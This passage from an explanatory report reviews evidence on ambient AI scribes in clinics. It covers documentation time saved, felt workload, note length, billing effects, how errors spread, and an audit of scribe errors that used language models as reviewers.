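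This study is the closest anyone has come to directly observing Bainbridge's first prediction. Work moved from writing to checking, and from during the visit to after it. But the study included only nine physicians, they always did the unaided encounter first in each pair, and the two encounters in a pair involved different patients. None of the scribes connected directly to the record, so the time after the visit also includes copying the notes across.

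Some of the best evidence from real clinics comes from Singapore General Hospital, where observers sat in the consulting room and timed the work. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) followed nine clinicians through 169 consultations, 78 of them with a scribe the hospital had built. They counted all the time a clinician spent at the computer before, during and right after the visit, including waiting for the draft, reviewing it, editing it and copying it over. Documentation time still fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, or 15%, so review offset only part of the saving.

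The total time per patient hardly changed, at 13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the visit with the scribe, compared with 70% without it. These results may be optimistic because Tan and colleagues recruited experienced users and let them choose which clinic sessions to compare. Even so, the scribe saved two of the nine clinicians no documentation time.

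In another observational study, *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, family physicians also spent "nontrivial time" curating the scribe's output before it went into the record. The researchers observed five of the 17 physicians in their clinics and had the other 12 walk them through their work.

### From the note to the whole working day

Saving time on notes helps a physician less if other computer work expands to fill that time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, is the largest study of this question. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received access to an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing how time use changed among clinicians with and without access, to remove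 stable differences between clinicians and trends that affect everyone.

For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (10%) but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the whole record (3%). Documentation time includes the review that clinicians do in the note-writing part of the record, so the 16.0 minutes are the saving after that review. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that the 2.6-minute difference went to messages from patients, test results and reading older notes, among other things, but they did not measure where the time went. The difference is also uncertain because the intervals around the two estimates overlap.

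Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant. Some alternative analyses did find a significant reduction, so a small benefit is possible. But clinicians in this study did over three hours of such work for every eight scheduled hours, so a few minutes less would hardly change their evenings.

Clinicians with a scribe also saw 0.49 more patients a week, about one extra visit every two weeks. None of the five health systems required extra visits in return for the scribe. The added visits, together with any changes in billing level, brought in about $167 a month per clinician. They also take up some of the time saved. For example, a clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save about 40 minutes of record time a week, and a half-hour visit every other week would use an average of 15 of those minutes. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory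 AI Scribes* (2026), a study of physicians at UCSF, warns that asking clinicians to see more patients could cancel the gains in well-being. Health systems may not insist on extra visits. Wachter told KFF Health News that scribes are "part of keeping doctors happy", and that many systems are softening their demand for a direct financial return because recruiting and retaining doctors is so expensive.

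The averages include everyone who had access, however little they used it. Only 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and they saved 27.3 minutes of documentation and 21.3 minutes of record time. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes of documentation, compared with 7.0 for surgical specialists. But clinicians chose how often to use the scribe, and those who found its notes quick to check had the most reason to keep using it. If the others used it more, they would probably save less time than the frequent users did.

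The same caution applies to results from Stanford's emergency department, where attending physicians chose at each visit whether to use the scribe. They used it in 18.2% of 10,344 encounters, more often for telemedicine and for younger and less severely ill patients. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that physicians using the scribe spent 72.6 fewer seconds per encounter on documentation during the shift, but 9.1 more seconds after it. Total record time was 56.6 seconds lower per encounter, so here too, more time spent elsewhere in the record offset some of the saving on notes.

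Physicians may have used the scribe for visits that were easier in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers checked for this by examining tasks that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders and answering messages, and found little difference. Easy visits are therefore less likely to explain the whole result. The paper translates the result into 24 minutes saved per eight-hour shift if a physician used the scribe for all 20 patients. At the actual rate of use, the same calculation gives a little over four minutes.

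The extra nine seconds are an average that includes many encounters with no after-shift documentation, so they probably come from a minority of notes that physicians finished late. The added time is trivial, but it matters more if those physicians were reviewing a draft hours after the visit, when they remembered less of the visit to check it against.

All these comparisons are between AI scribes and physicians who mostly write their own notes. For physicians who previously had a human scribe, the software can mean more work. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a 2025 pilot by Morey and colleagues with 710 emergency encounters. Physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients when an AI scribe wrote the draft and 1.8 minutes when a person did, and they wrote more of the text themselves with the AI. This shift of effort onto the physician may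 be common, because software is cheaper than human scribes. At UW Health, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe has fallen from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say has cut costs by $4.4 million.

### What the logs leave out

Most of these figures come from the electronic health record's activity log, which records typing better than reading. In the Stanford study, the log stopped counting after five seconds without activity. At 238 words a minute, a physician reads about 20 words in that time. The log may therefore miss some of the time a physician spends reading a long paragraph without touching the mouse, though it would count nearly all the time spent typing it. The UCSF study used the same kind of log. If this undercounting is common, logs overstate the time scribes save, because a scribe replaces typing with reading.

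Other measures err in the opposite direction. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* relied on record-time data that could not distinguish active work from a record left open while the clinician talked to the patient, and notes that this might have hidden some of the scribe's benefit. The direction of the error depends on the log, so two studies that report "time in notes" may have measured different things.

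A log also misses work done in another program. Some of the physicians in Murray's simulation edited the draft in the scribe's own application and then pasted the text into the record. The record's log would have shown a note that appeared within seconds, with no sign of the review. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, a study of a European health system, had the reverse problem because it used the vendor's editing data from the scribe, which did not include changes clinicians made later in the record. The researchers excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, since a clinician might have used such a note as it was, ignored it or corrected it elsewhere.

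The observers in Singapore avoided these problems by watching people work, and the 15% saving they found is fairly close to the 10% in the largest log study. The two studies differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that hidden review does not cancel the whole saving. The typical saving is probably real but modest, on the order of a minute per note for people who choose to use a scribe.

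### Why the work can feel lighter when the clock barely moves

Felt workload improved more consistently than time did. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) surveyed 79 clinicians in Hawaii before and during a three-month pilot and examined the record logs of the 45 who used the scribe most. The table compares their results with those of the trials that measured both time and strain.

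| Study and scribe | Time on notes | Felt workload and strain |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | 9.5% less than control | Task load down 31.7 points out of 400, exhaustion down 0.23 out of 4; both intervals just include zero |
| Same trial, DAX | No significant change | Task load down 39.9 points, exhaustion down 0.32; both significant |
| Wisconsin trial in Consultant360, Abridge | 22 minutes a day less | Exhaustion and disengagement down 0.44 on a five-point scale; little change in professional fulfillment |
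| Chowdhury and colleagues, two products | One product 3 minutes a day better than the other | Personal and work-related burnout scores down with both |
| Harvey and colleagues, Abridge | 13.6 minutes a day less among heavy users | Mental demand down 46%; change in burnout not significant |

The DAX result is the most telling because physicians who saved no measurable time reported at least as much relief as those who did. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the study of 8,581 clinicians, similarly thought the time savings were too small to fully explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies had found.

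Clinicians are also poor judges of how much time they save. At UCSF, 86.5% of the 252 physicians who answered a survey said the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their estimates of the time saved were not associated with the change in their logged time. A physician whose logged time had not changed still had a predicted 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" reduced it. In Hawaii, the number of clinicians who reported eight or more hours a week of record work outside clinic fell from 25 to 6, but heavy users' logs showed a decrease of 3.6 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant.

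Such reports may still be accurate about effort. The UCSF researchers suggest that a scribe spares physicians from having to remember what happened in the visit, which could feel like saved time even when the measured time is unchanged. Without a scribe, a physician has to listen, decide what matters, and remember it or type it, all at once. With one, the physician doesn't have to type during the visit and has a record of the conversation to fall back on. In interviews afterward, ten Wisconsin practitioners described a lower mental load and more attention to the patient. Checking a draft may be more pleasant than typing a note from memory at the end of the day, even if both take three minutes.

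Expectation is another possible explanation. Physicians know whether they are using a scribe, and nearly everyone in these studies had volunteered. The UCLA study recruited through department leaders and mass emails, and the Wisconsin study required participants to be willing to use the tool. Volunteers who got a scribe may rate their work more favorably, and those assigned to a control group may rate theirs less favorably. The Hawaii study had no control group, its surveys were not anonymous, and one question was about how mentally demanding "writing notes" was. A physician who now mostly reviews notes could give a low rating without considering the work of reviewing.

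It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to expectation. A novelty effect might have faded during the 24-week Wisconsin trial, and the improvement did not noticeably fade, but expectation can also last for months. A fairer test would give some volunteers a different tool that they also expected to help. The Duke trial comes closest because everyone received a scribe. Burnout scores in that trial fell by similar amounts with both products, even though one saved more time. This result is equally consistent with expectation and with relief that does not depend on the minutes saved.

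Bainbridge's first prediction, read strongly, is that checking the draft takes physicians as much effort as the scribe saves them. The evidence is against this for the average volunteer. Time on notes usually falls even when observers include time spent reviewing the draft, total record time falls somewhat less, and people feel less burdened. There is good evidence for a weaker reading, that checking takes back part of the saving. The strong reading may also hold for some individuals. One clinician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". At UCSF, physicians who were already quick at notes gained the least. Physicians who gave up on the scribe, or never wanted one, contribute little to any of these averages.

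Some of the relief may also come from physicians checking the drafts less, which would improve every measure in the table. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported "occasionally" finding clinically significant inaccuracies in the drafts, so at least some of them were still checking, but they could not report errors they missed.

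## Longer notes and the people who read them later

Time logs record how long the signer spends on a note, but other people have to read it afterward. If AI scribes make notes longer, some of the effort physicians save may become reading time for colleagues, billing staff, and the same physicians at the next visit.

### Whether AI scribes lengthen notes

*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies and concluded that AI scribes reduced documentation time but made notes longer. Only two of the six studies reported note length. One found 30 to 50 more words per note, and the other found 542 more characters, or about 90 words.

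The figure of 30 to 50 words comes from a pilot in Wisconsin dermatology clinics. Cao, Silkey and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-driven digital scribes in clinical documentation*, gave Microsoft's DAX to 12 clinicians, ten of whom kept it. Their average note grew from 4,412 to 4,617 characters, or by about 34 words. However, the two clinicians who used DAX in more than 70% of encounters wrote slightly shorter notes than before, which is hard to explain if the software adds text. The reported averages are also inconsistent, because the average for all ten users is lower than the average for either of the two groups that make up the ten. The pilot began in 2021 with an early version of DAX that still relied partly on human scribes.

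Owens, Wilda and colleagues (2024), in *The association between use of ambient voice technology documentation*, studied 110 primary care clinicians, but the 542-character figure comes from only the 19 who used DAX in more than 60% of visits. Like Cao and colleagues, they compared these clinicians' notes before and after, without a control group.

The missing control group matters because notes were growing long before AI scribes. EHRIntelligence reports that the median note at one academic medical center grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and that more of each note repeated the patient's previous one. Medicare changed its billing rules in January 2021, partly to reduce documentation. Epic Research's *Two years after coding changes sought to decrease documentation notes remain bloated* examined 1.7 billion outpatient notes from before and after the change. According to Healthcare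 Dive, clinicians spent 11.1% less time writing notes in 2023 than in 2020, but the average note still grew from 4,628 to 5,002 characters. Clinicians were therefore already producing longer notes in less time, so the scribe may not have caused any of the 205-character increase in dermatology.

*Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It compared the three months before and after 92 clinicians at Sutter Health in California received the Abridge scribe in 2024. Progress notes grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, while time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. At the growth rate in Epic's data, notes would have grown by only about 30 characters, so the scribe probably caused most of the increase. This study had no control group either, and Sutter had hand-picked the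 clinicians.

Li and colleagues compared 6,026 outpatient notes from Mass General Brigham, matched by clinician, from before and after the arrival of DAX or Abridge. With both products, the history of the present illness became longer, while the assessment and plan changed much less. This makes sense because the history is the part that a recording captures best.

By contrast, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found shorter notes in the emergency department cohort at Stanford. After adjustment for differences between patients, notes written with the scribe were 690 characters, or about 114 words, shorter (95% confidence interval 273 to 1,107 characters).

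| Study and setting | Average characters without the scribe | Change with the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, dermatology | 4,412 | +205 (5%) |
| Stults and colleagues, primary care | 5,035 | +348 (7%) |
| Stults and colleagues, medical subspecialties | 8,502 | +222 (3%) |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | 11,087 | −690 after adjustment (about 6%) |

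### Why the results differ

Stanford's emergency notes started out more than twice as long as Sutter's primary care notes, and physicians had typed little of them. Templates fill a note with standard phrases and material from elsewhere in the record. The Stanford researchers suggest that physicians relied less on such text when they had a draft. A few drafted sentences about an ankle injury can shorten a note if they replace a long block of template text, but lengthen it if the physician used to type only two lines. Epic Research also found that notes became shorter at organizations whose clinicians cut back on templates and on copying and pasting.

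Other results fit this explanation loosely. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging*, which paired DAX with a standardized template, the seven heaviest users' notes became 35% shorter, but this too could easily be chance. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that several health systems saw the greatest benefit among clinicians who were behind on their notes, talked longer with patients or typically wrote long summaries. But the medical subspecialists at Sutter also started with long notes, and theirs grew a little, so starting length cannot be the whole explanation.

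The Stanford result is also less secure than its confidence interval suggests. Physicians there used the scribe more for patients who were less ill. Notes for patients in the second most urgent category were about 4,450 characters longer than notes for those in the fourth, so a small difference in severity that the adjustment missed could produce a gap of 690 characters. The paper's checks for such differences did not test note length. A footnote describes the measure as "total physician-generated note characters". If that leaves out text from the AI, the complete notes may have been longer with the scribe.

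Measured note length also depends on whether researchers use the draft or the signed note. In the Melbourne emergency department that Akhlaghi and colleagues studied, the median draft had 168 words and the median signed note 203, because doctors added far more than they deleted. Clinicians in the English pilot, by contrast, cut a lot. Medical students in a study that *The Impact of AI Scribes on Streamlining Clinical Documentation* summarizes removed irrelevant text, added context, and complained about the length of the drafts. Most comparisons use signed notes, which reflect both the software and the editing. If a physician spends time trimming a wordy draft to normal length, the character count of the signed note doesn't show that work.

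AI scribes probably make outpatient notes slightly longer, by perhaps 5%, and most of the growth is in the history. There is too little evidence to say whether they make emergency notes shorter.

### Why extra text stays in

A ten-minute conversation contains around 1,500 words, many of which no physician would write down. Typing limits what goes into a note. At 52 words a minute, a 20-word sentence takes 23 seconds to type, so a busy physician leaves out the patient's remark that her shoulder also ached on holiday. Software can include the remark in practically no time.

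Physicians who write their own notes decide what is worth adding. When an AI drafts the note, they have to decide what to remove, which means reading each sentence, judging whether anyone might need it, and deleting it if not. Under time pressure, it is easiest to leave everything in. That also feels safer, because a detail that looks useless today could matter in a lawsuit or an insurer's audit.

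Later readers spend time on the text that the signer kept. The clinicians at Sutter saved 54 seconds per appointment, but their progress notes grew by about 46 words, which take 12 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Four or five full readings of the added text would therefore use up the time saved. The 19 heavy users in Owens and colleagues' study saved 108 seconds and added 23 seconds of reading, which is nearly the same ratio. Many notes are never read in full five times, so there is usually a net saving of time. The balance is least favorable for patients with complicated illnesses, because many people consult their notes.

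Reading speed gives only a rough estimate of the time colleagues lose to longer notes. A colleague who skims loses less than 12 seconds, but one searching the extra sentences for a single fact may lose more. Healthcare Dive cites research that links longer notes to repetition and "information overload", which makes it harder for clinicians to use the record to direct care. The histories that Li and colleagues analyzed also had longer sentences and more complex vocabulary, but they were more coherent and less ambiguous. Their wording was more predictable too, which may make it harder for a skimming reader to notice what is unusual about a patient.

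According to Medical Economics, Seuren and colleagues also found in their review that AI notes were longer than clinicians' own, and they warned that the extra length can create more follow-up work. They found that the notes lose much of the patient's story, including values, worries and the experience of being ill. A longer note can therefore still omit what a particular reader needs.

Patients, by contrast, may want the detail and can take their time over it, and they more often struggle with vocabulary than with length. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compares 71,173 draft sections with their signed versions to examine how editing changes everyday words and clinical terms, and cites patients' understanding and trust as reasons these changes matter. A physician who replaces "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction"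 helps a coder and perhaps a cardiologist, but makes the note harder for the patient to understand.

### The case for fuller notes

Physicians leave things out of notes because they forget them or run out of time, and a later reader may need the missing information. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy clinicians often omit longstanding conditions and understate how complex a decision was. If a scribe records a patient's kidney disease in a note about a cough, the next physician may choose a safer painkiller. Dai and colleagues also suggest that more complete records could lead to earlier treatment of chronic illness.

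Clinicians often describe this benefit themselves. Those at Sutter praised the completeness of the notes in free-text survey answers, and one valued knowing that the notes were saved even on days too busy to finish the charts. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analyzed clinicians' Reddit posts from 2023 to 2025. Some posters said the scribe kept details they would have forgotten, and others described cutting unwanted detail. Anonymous posts cannot show how common either experience is, especially since the researchers deliberately searched for problems.

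Fuller notes can also save the signer work later. US hospitals employ staff who look for gaps in notes and send the physician questions about them, and *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* describes answering these questions as a known cause of documentation burden. A physician who takes 20 seconds to cut a relevant detail may need several minutes to restore it the following week.

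But longer notes are not always more thorough. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, reviewers of 18 pairs of notes rated the AI versions more thorough and better organized. When Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared notes from 11 AI scribes with human notes on five standardized primary care visits, however, the human notes were more thorough, better organized, and more useful. The results may differ because a clinician with a waiting room full of patients writes a worse note than someone taking part in a test. If so, the scribe's advantage in thoroughness is greatest when clinicians have the least time, which is also when they are least likely to check the draft.

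### What happens to an error after the signature

In the editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the scribe a "gateway technology" because what it records and how it arranges the information determine what other software later has to work with. They recommend evaluating the whole system around the scribe, including how care continues when the scribe fails. Sorin and Klang (2026) replied in *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter to *JMIR Medical Informatics*, that most evaluations assess only the quality of the draft, although a signed note continues to affect care. The note is read by other clinicians, copied into later notes and summarized in referrals. Orders, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may also rely on it.

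Suppose the woman with the painful shoulder stopped taking ibuprofen in the spring, but her doctor signs a note that still lists it. The doctor refers her to a surgeon, and the referral letter repeats the error. Before an operation, a nurse tells her to stop taking ibuprofen, and she may not mention that she already has. At her next visit to the family doctor, the scribe drafts a note using the medicines in her record, and ibuprofen appears again.

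The mistake is now harder for the family doctor to catch. When it first appeared in a draft, the doctor could have caught it by remembering the conversation or comparing the draft with an older, correct record. Now the draft matches the record because the error was copied from there. Each copy makes the mistake look better supported, though all the copies have one source.

An omission is even harder to trace, because a pharmacist may notice a wrong dose but has no way to question a symptom that isn't in the note. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who mentions breathlessness. If the note leaves it out, the next clinician does not know anyone discussed it. If the note omits the reason for a plan, a later clinician may continue the plan without knowing why it began.

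Copying and pasting spread mistakes through records long before AI scribes, as Sorin and Klang acknowledge. A scribe adds another source of errors but may also remove some older ones, since a draft from today's conversation can replace a paragraph that someone would have copied from last year. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also note that tired, overloaded clinicians make errors, which a scribe might reduce. Neither the editorial nor the letter measures how often an AI error spreads or harms a patient. Sorin and Klang propose tracing errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note into later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries, and recording whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care.

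### Billing as a reason for length

In the United States, a fuller note can bring in more money. Under fee-for-service payment, a physician can charge more for a visit when the note supports a more complex decision. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private plans more for members with more recorded diagnoses, and the plans sometimes share that money with clinicians. Vendors advertise this, and Dai and colleagues quote one that says its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". They also cite a study at a Texas oncology practice in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

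The most careful estimate comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at UCSF between January 2023 and April 2025. It compared the 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with the rest on changes in billed relative value units, which Medicare uses to set payment for each service. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates, and insurers denied their claims no more often than other physicians' claims.

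The adopters also saw 0.80 more patients a week. Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* reports that an accompanying editorial put the gains at 5.8% for units and 2.8% for visits. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more per visit. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* describes an increase of about seven units at Providence, another US health system, with no change in visits per day.

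Higher billing per visit could mean that physicians did more, recorded more of what they had always done, or claimed for more than they did. Holmgren and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They also did not measure note length, so their results show that physicians had a financial reason to keep detail in notes, but not that they acted on it. The study did not examine the notes' quality, although UCSF announced that productivity had risen "without compromising documentation quality". Claim denials did not increase, but this is weak evidence that the billing was justified, because an insurer can approve a claim and pay it at a lower level.

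Some insurers have since begun to do this. According to Dai and colleagues, in October 2025 Cigna started automatically lowering many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the charge, and Aetna Better Health introduced similar reviews. The UCSF data end six months before Cigna's change. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) describes a PwC survey in which nearly 70% of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs.

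The size of the effect is in dispute. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute study that describes one health system with $1,004 more revenue per provider each month, about four times the UCSF figure. *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers attributed $942 million in added costs through 2025 to AI-assisted hospital coding. That estimate concerns coding software rather than scribes. Hospitals dispute it, according to *Blue Cross Says AI-Enabled Hospital Coding Added $942 Million In Costs* (KLIF, 2026). The companies that make billing tools blame the payment system, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

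*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analyzes online discussions in which several clinicians doubted that a scribe let them see more patients, and many valued it for completeness and for capturing the wording that insurers require. Dai and colleagues expect insurers' countermeasures to erode the extra revenue over time. Physicians would still have a reason to keep the detail, because an insurer that reduces payment on poorly documented claims would pay less for a visit with a short note.

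## The errors a reviewer has to find

A longer draft takes longer to read, but its errors are not necessarily harder to find. The physician can spot some errors from the text alone, and others only by comparing the text with a memory of the visit. Omissions are the hardest to find, because the physician has to remember something that is not in the draft.

### What it takes to notice an error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, collected errors made by three commercial AI scribes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The draft still included a physical examination that described the patient's rash. A physician can recognize this kind of hallucination by reading the draft, because it describes something they know never happened.

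A wrong detail is harder to catch when the note has the right subject. Another clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the draft recorded 500 mg up to four times a day. That is half the maximum dose the clinician gave, but it is an ordinary dose, so the line looks fine to a physician who remembers only recommending paracetamol. To catch the error, the physician has to remember the number of tablets or look it up.

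An omission leaves nothing on the page to compare. One clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the draft recorded a prescription and left out the allergy status. To notice this, the physician has to recall the exchange unprompted or go through a mental list of what the note should contain. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. Language models that check notes have the same weakness, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

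A reviewer can spot a missing fact more easily when it leaves a blank under a fixed heading, such as "Allergies", than when it has no set place in the note. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) describes a draft for a patient with pneumonia that left out the recommendation to admit the patient to the hospital. A plan that lists treatment and tests can look complete without that recommendation.

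Some hallucinations are also much easier to spot than others. Anyone would question the draft that named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. But when a patient said the pain "started yesterday", another draft dated it to mid-morning on August 9, 2026. Few physicians would remember whether the patient mentioned a time of day, and the precise date makes the note look careful.

### An audit of 565 AI drafts

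Fox and colleagues published their audit in August 2026. They ran 142 consultations through the three unnamed scribes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40, most of them with details that scribes tend to get wrong. One scribe produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

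The language model Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times, usually looking for one type of error at a time. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to examine further. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, then separately compared each candidate with the full note and transcript. Both were told to reject a candidate if rejection was at all defensible, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 candidates that survived came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

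The 618 findings amount to roughly 265 distinct errors, because different searches often found the same error. The table shows the five largest groups and a smaller group that did not fit any published category of scribe error.

| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medications | 111 | 47 | 33 | A blood-pressure drug listed in place of the ibuprofen a patient takes for cramps |
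| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient who gave his name as John Smith described as a woman |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no mention of gastroenteritis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" turned into a calendar date |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | 13 | 10 | Findings from a telephone call recorded as observed |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A thumb splint the clinician had decided against |

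In the most dangerous example, the recording missed a chest-pain patient's answer to the allergy question, and the draft listed a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so a later clinician who trusted the note might withhold it. The physician in the room may have heard the answer and could correct the line, but a colleague reading the signed note could not.

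The retracted treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still. The clinician proposed it and then said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", but two of the scribes recorded it as treatment given. All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they cannot show how often such errors happen. But people often correct themselves when they talk, and the error is easy to miss because the physician did say the words. Plans recorded as completed are also easy to miss. One draft listed a heart tracing as done when the clinician still had to arrange it with reception, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. A physician who remembers discussing the test or the drugs may read the line as correct.

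The 31.3% applies to this set of consultations. None of the scribes had a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex, or a reliable date for the visit. Excluding the identities and dates they invented, the rate falls to 24.8%. All the missing diagnoses came from one scribe. The rate also varied by source, from 43.4% for the British recordings to 13.5% for ten scenarios that one team member wrote without knowing about the planted details. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that notes need evaluation. They did publish their prompts and all 618 findings, but not the notes.

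If the rate in real clinics were similar, a physician who signs 20 drafts a day would see five or six with a verified error. Errors would then be far more common than the rare signals that vigilance researchers study, and physicians would often be reminded that drafts can be wrong. But each of the most harmful kinds of error is still rare, so a physician who corrects an invented date every morning gets little practice at spotting a false allergy.

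### Why published error rates disagree

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the instructions they gave the reviewing models. They had the stricter of the two models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors. This time they told it to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same, but the share of candidate errors upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

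| Review standard | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreaker, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review kept every error that the full panel had upheld and added 889 more. With the same software, a hospital could therefore honestly report that 28% of its drafts need correcting by the full panel's standard, or 97% by the lenient one. Neither figure is the true rate, because people can reasonably disagree about what a note must contain.

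Physicians may be closer to the lenient standard. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians 33 verified errors mixed with 13 candidates that the panel had considered important but rejected. The clinicians upheld 32 of the verified errors, which suggests that the audit produced few false alarms, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be real errors. They may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement with one another was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two physicians who review the same draft equally carefully may therefore correct different things.

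The standard also affects which types of error seem common. Under the strict instruction, the models upheld 32.2% of the candidate errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of the candidate fabrications, both of which could be checked against the transcript. They upheld only 6.1% of the candidate omissions, because confirming an omission requires judging whether the missing fact belonged in the note. As a result, omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier studies with human reviewers. If the models had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest group.

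Part of the difference comes from what counts as missing. The models treated a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note, and they had rejected ten of a sample of 40 rejected omissions for this reason. A human reviewer might still call a drug missing if it appears in the history but not in the medication list, where the next clinician will look. The 23.1% therefore probably understates what physicians would consider missing, and omissions may well be the most common error in drafts.

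The search method also affects which errors are found. Kernberg and colleagues listed everything each note should contain and checked ChatGPT-4's notes of 14 simulated visits against the list, which is a good way to find omissions. They counted 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. The model is long out of date, so these numbers are a poor guide to current scribes. Kernberg and colleagues also ran each transcript three times, and only 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes. If newer scribes are still inconsistent in this way, physicians will find it hard to learn where to look for errors.

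Studies also divide by different things. In a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in AI notes. That sounds far better than one note in three. But if each sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that the note contains at least one is

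*1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%*

The real share would be lower if errors cluster in a few notes, but the two figures could come from equally reliable software. Studies that count errors the same way can agree more closely. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, and physicians in a UC Davis pilot reported an omission in 18% of theirs.

### Whether the software writes better notes than people

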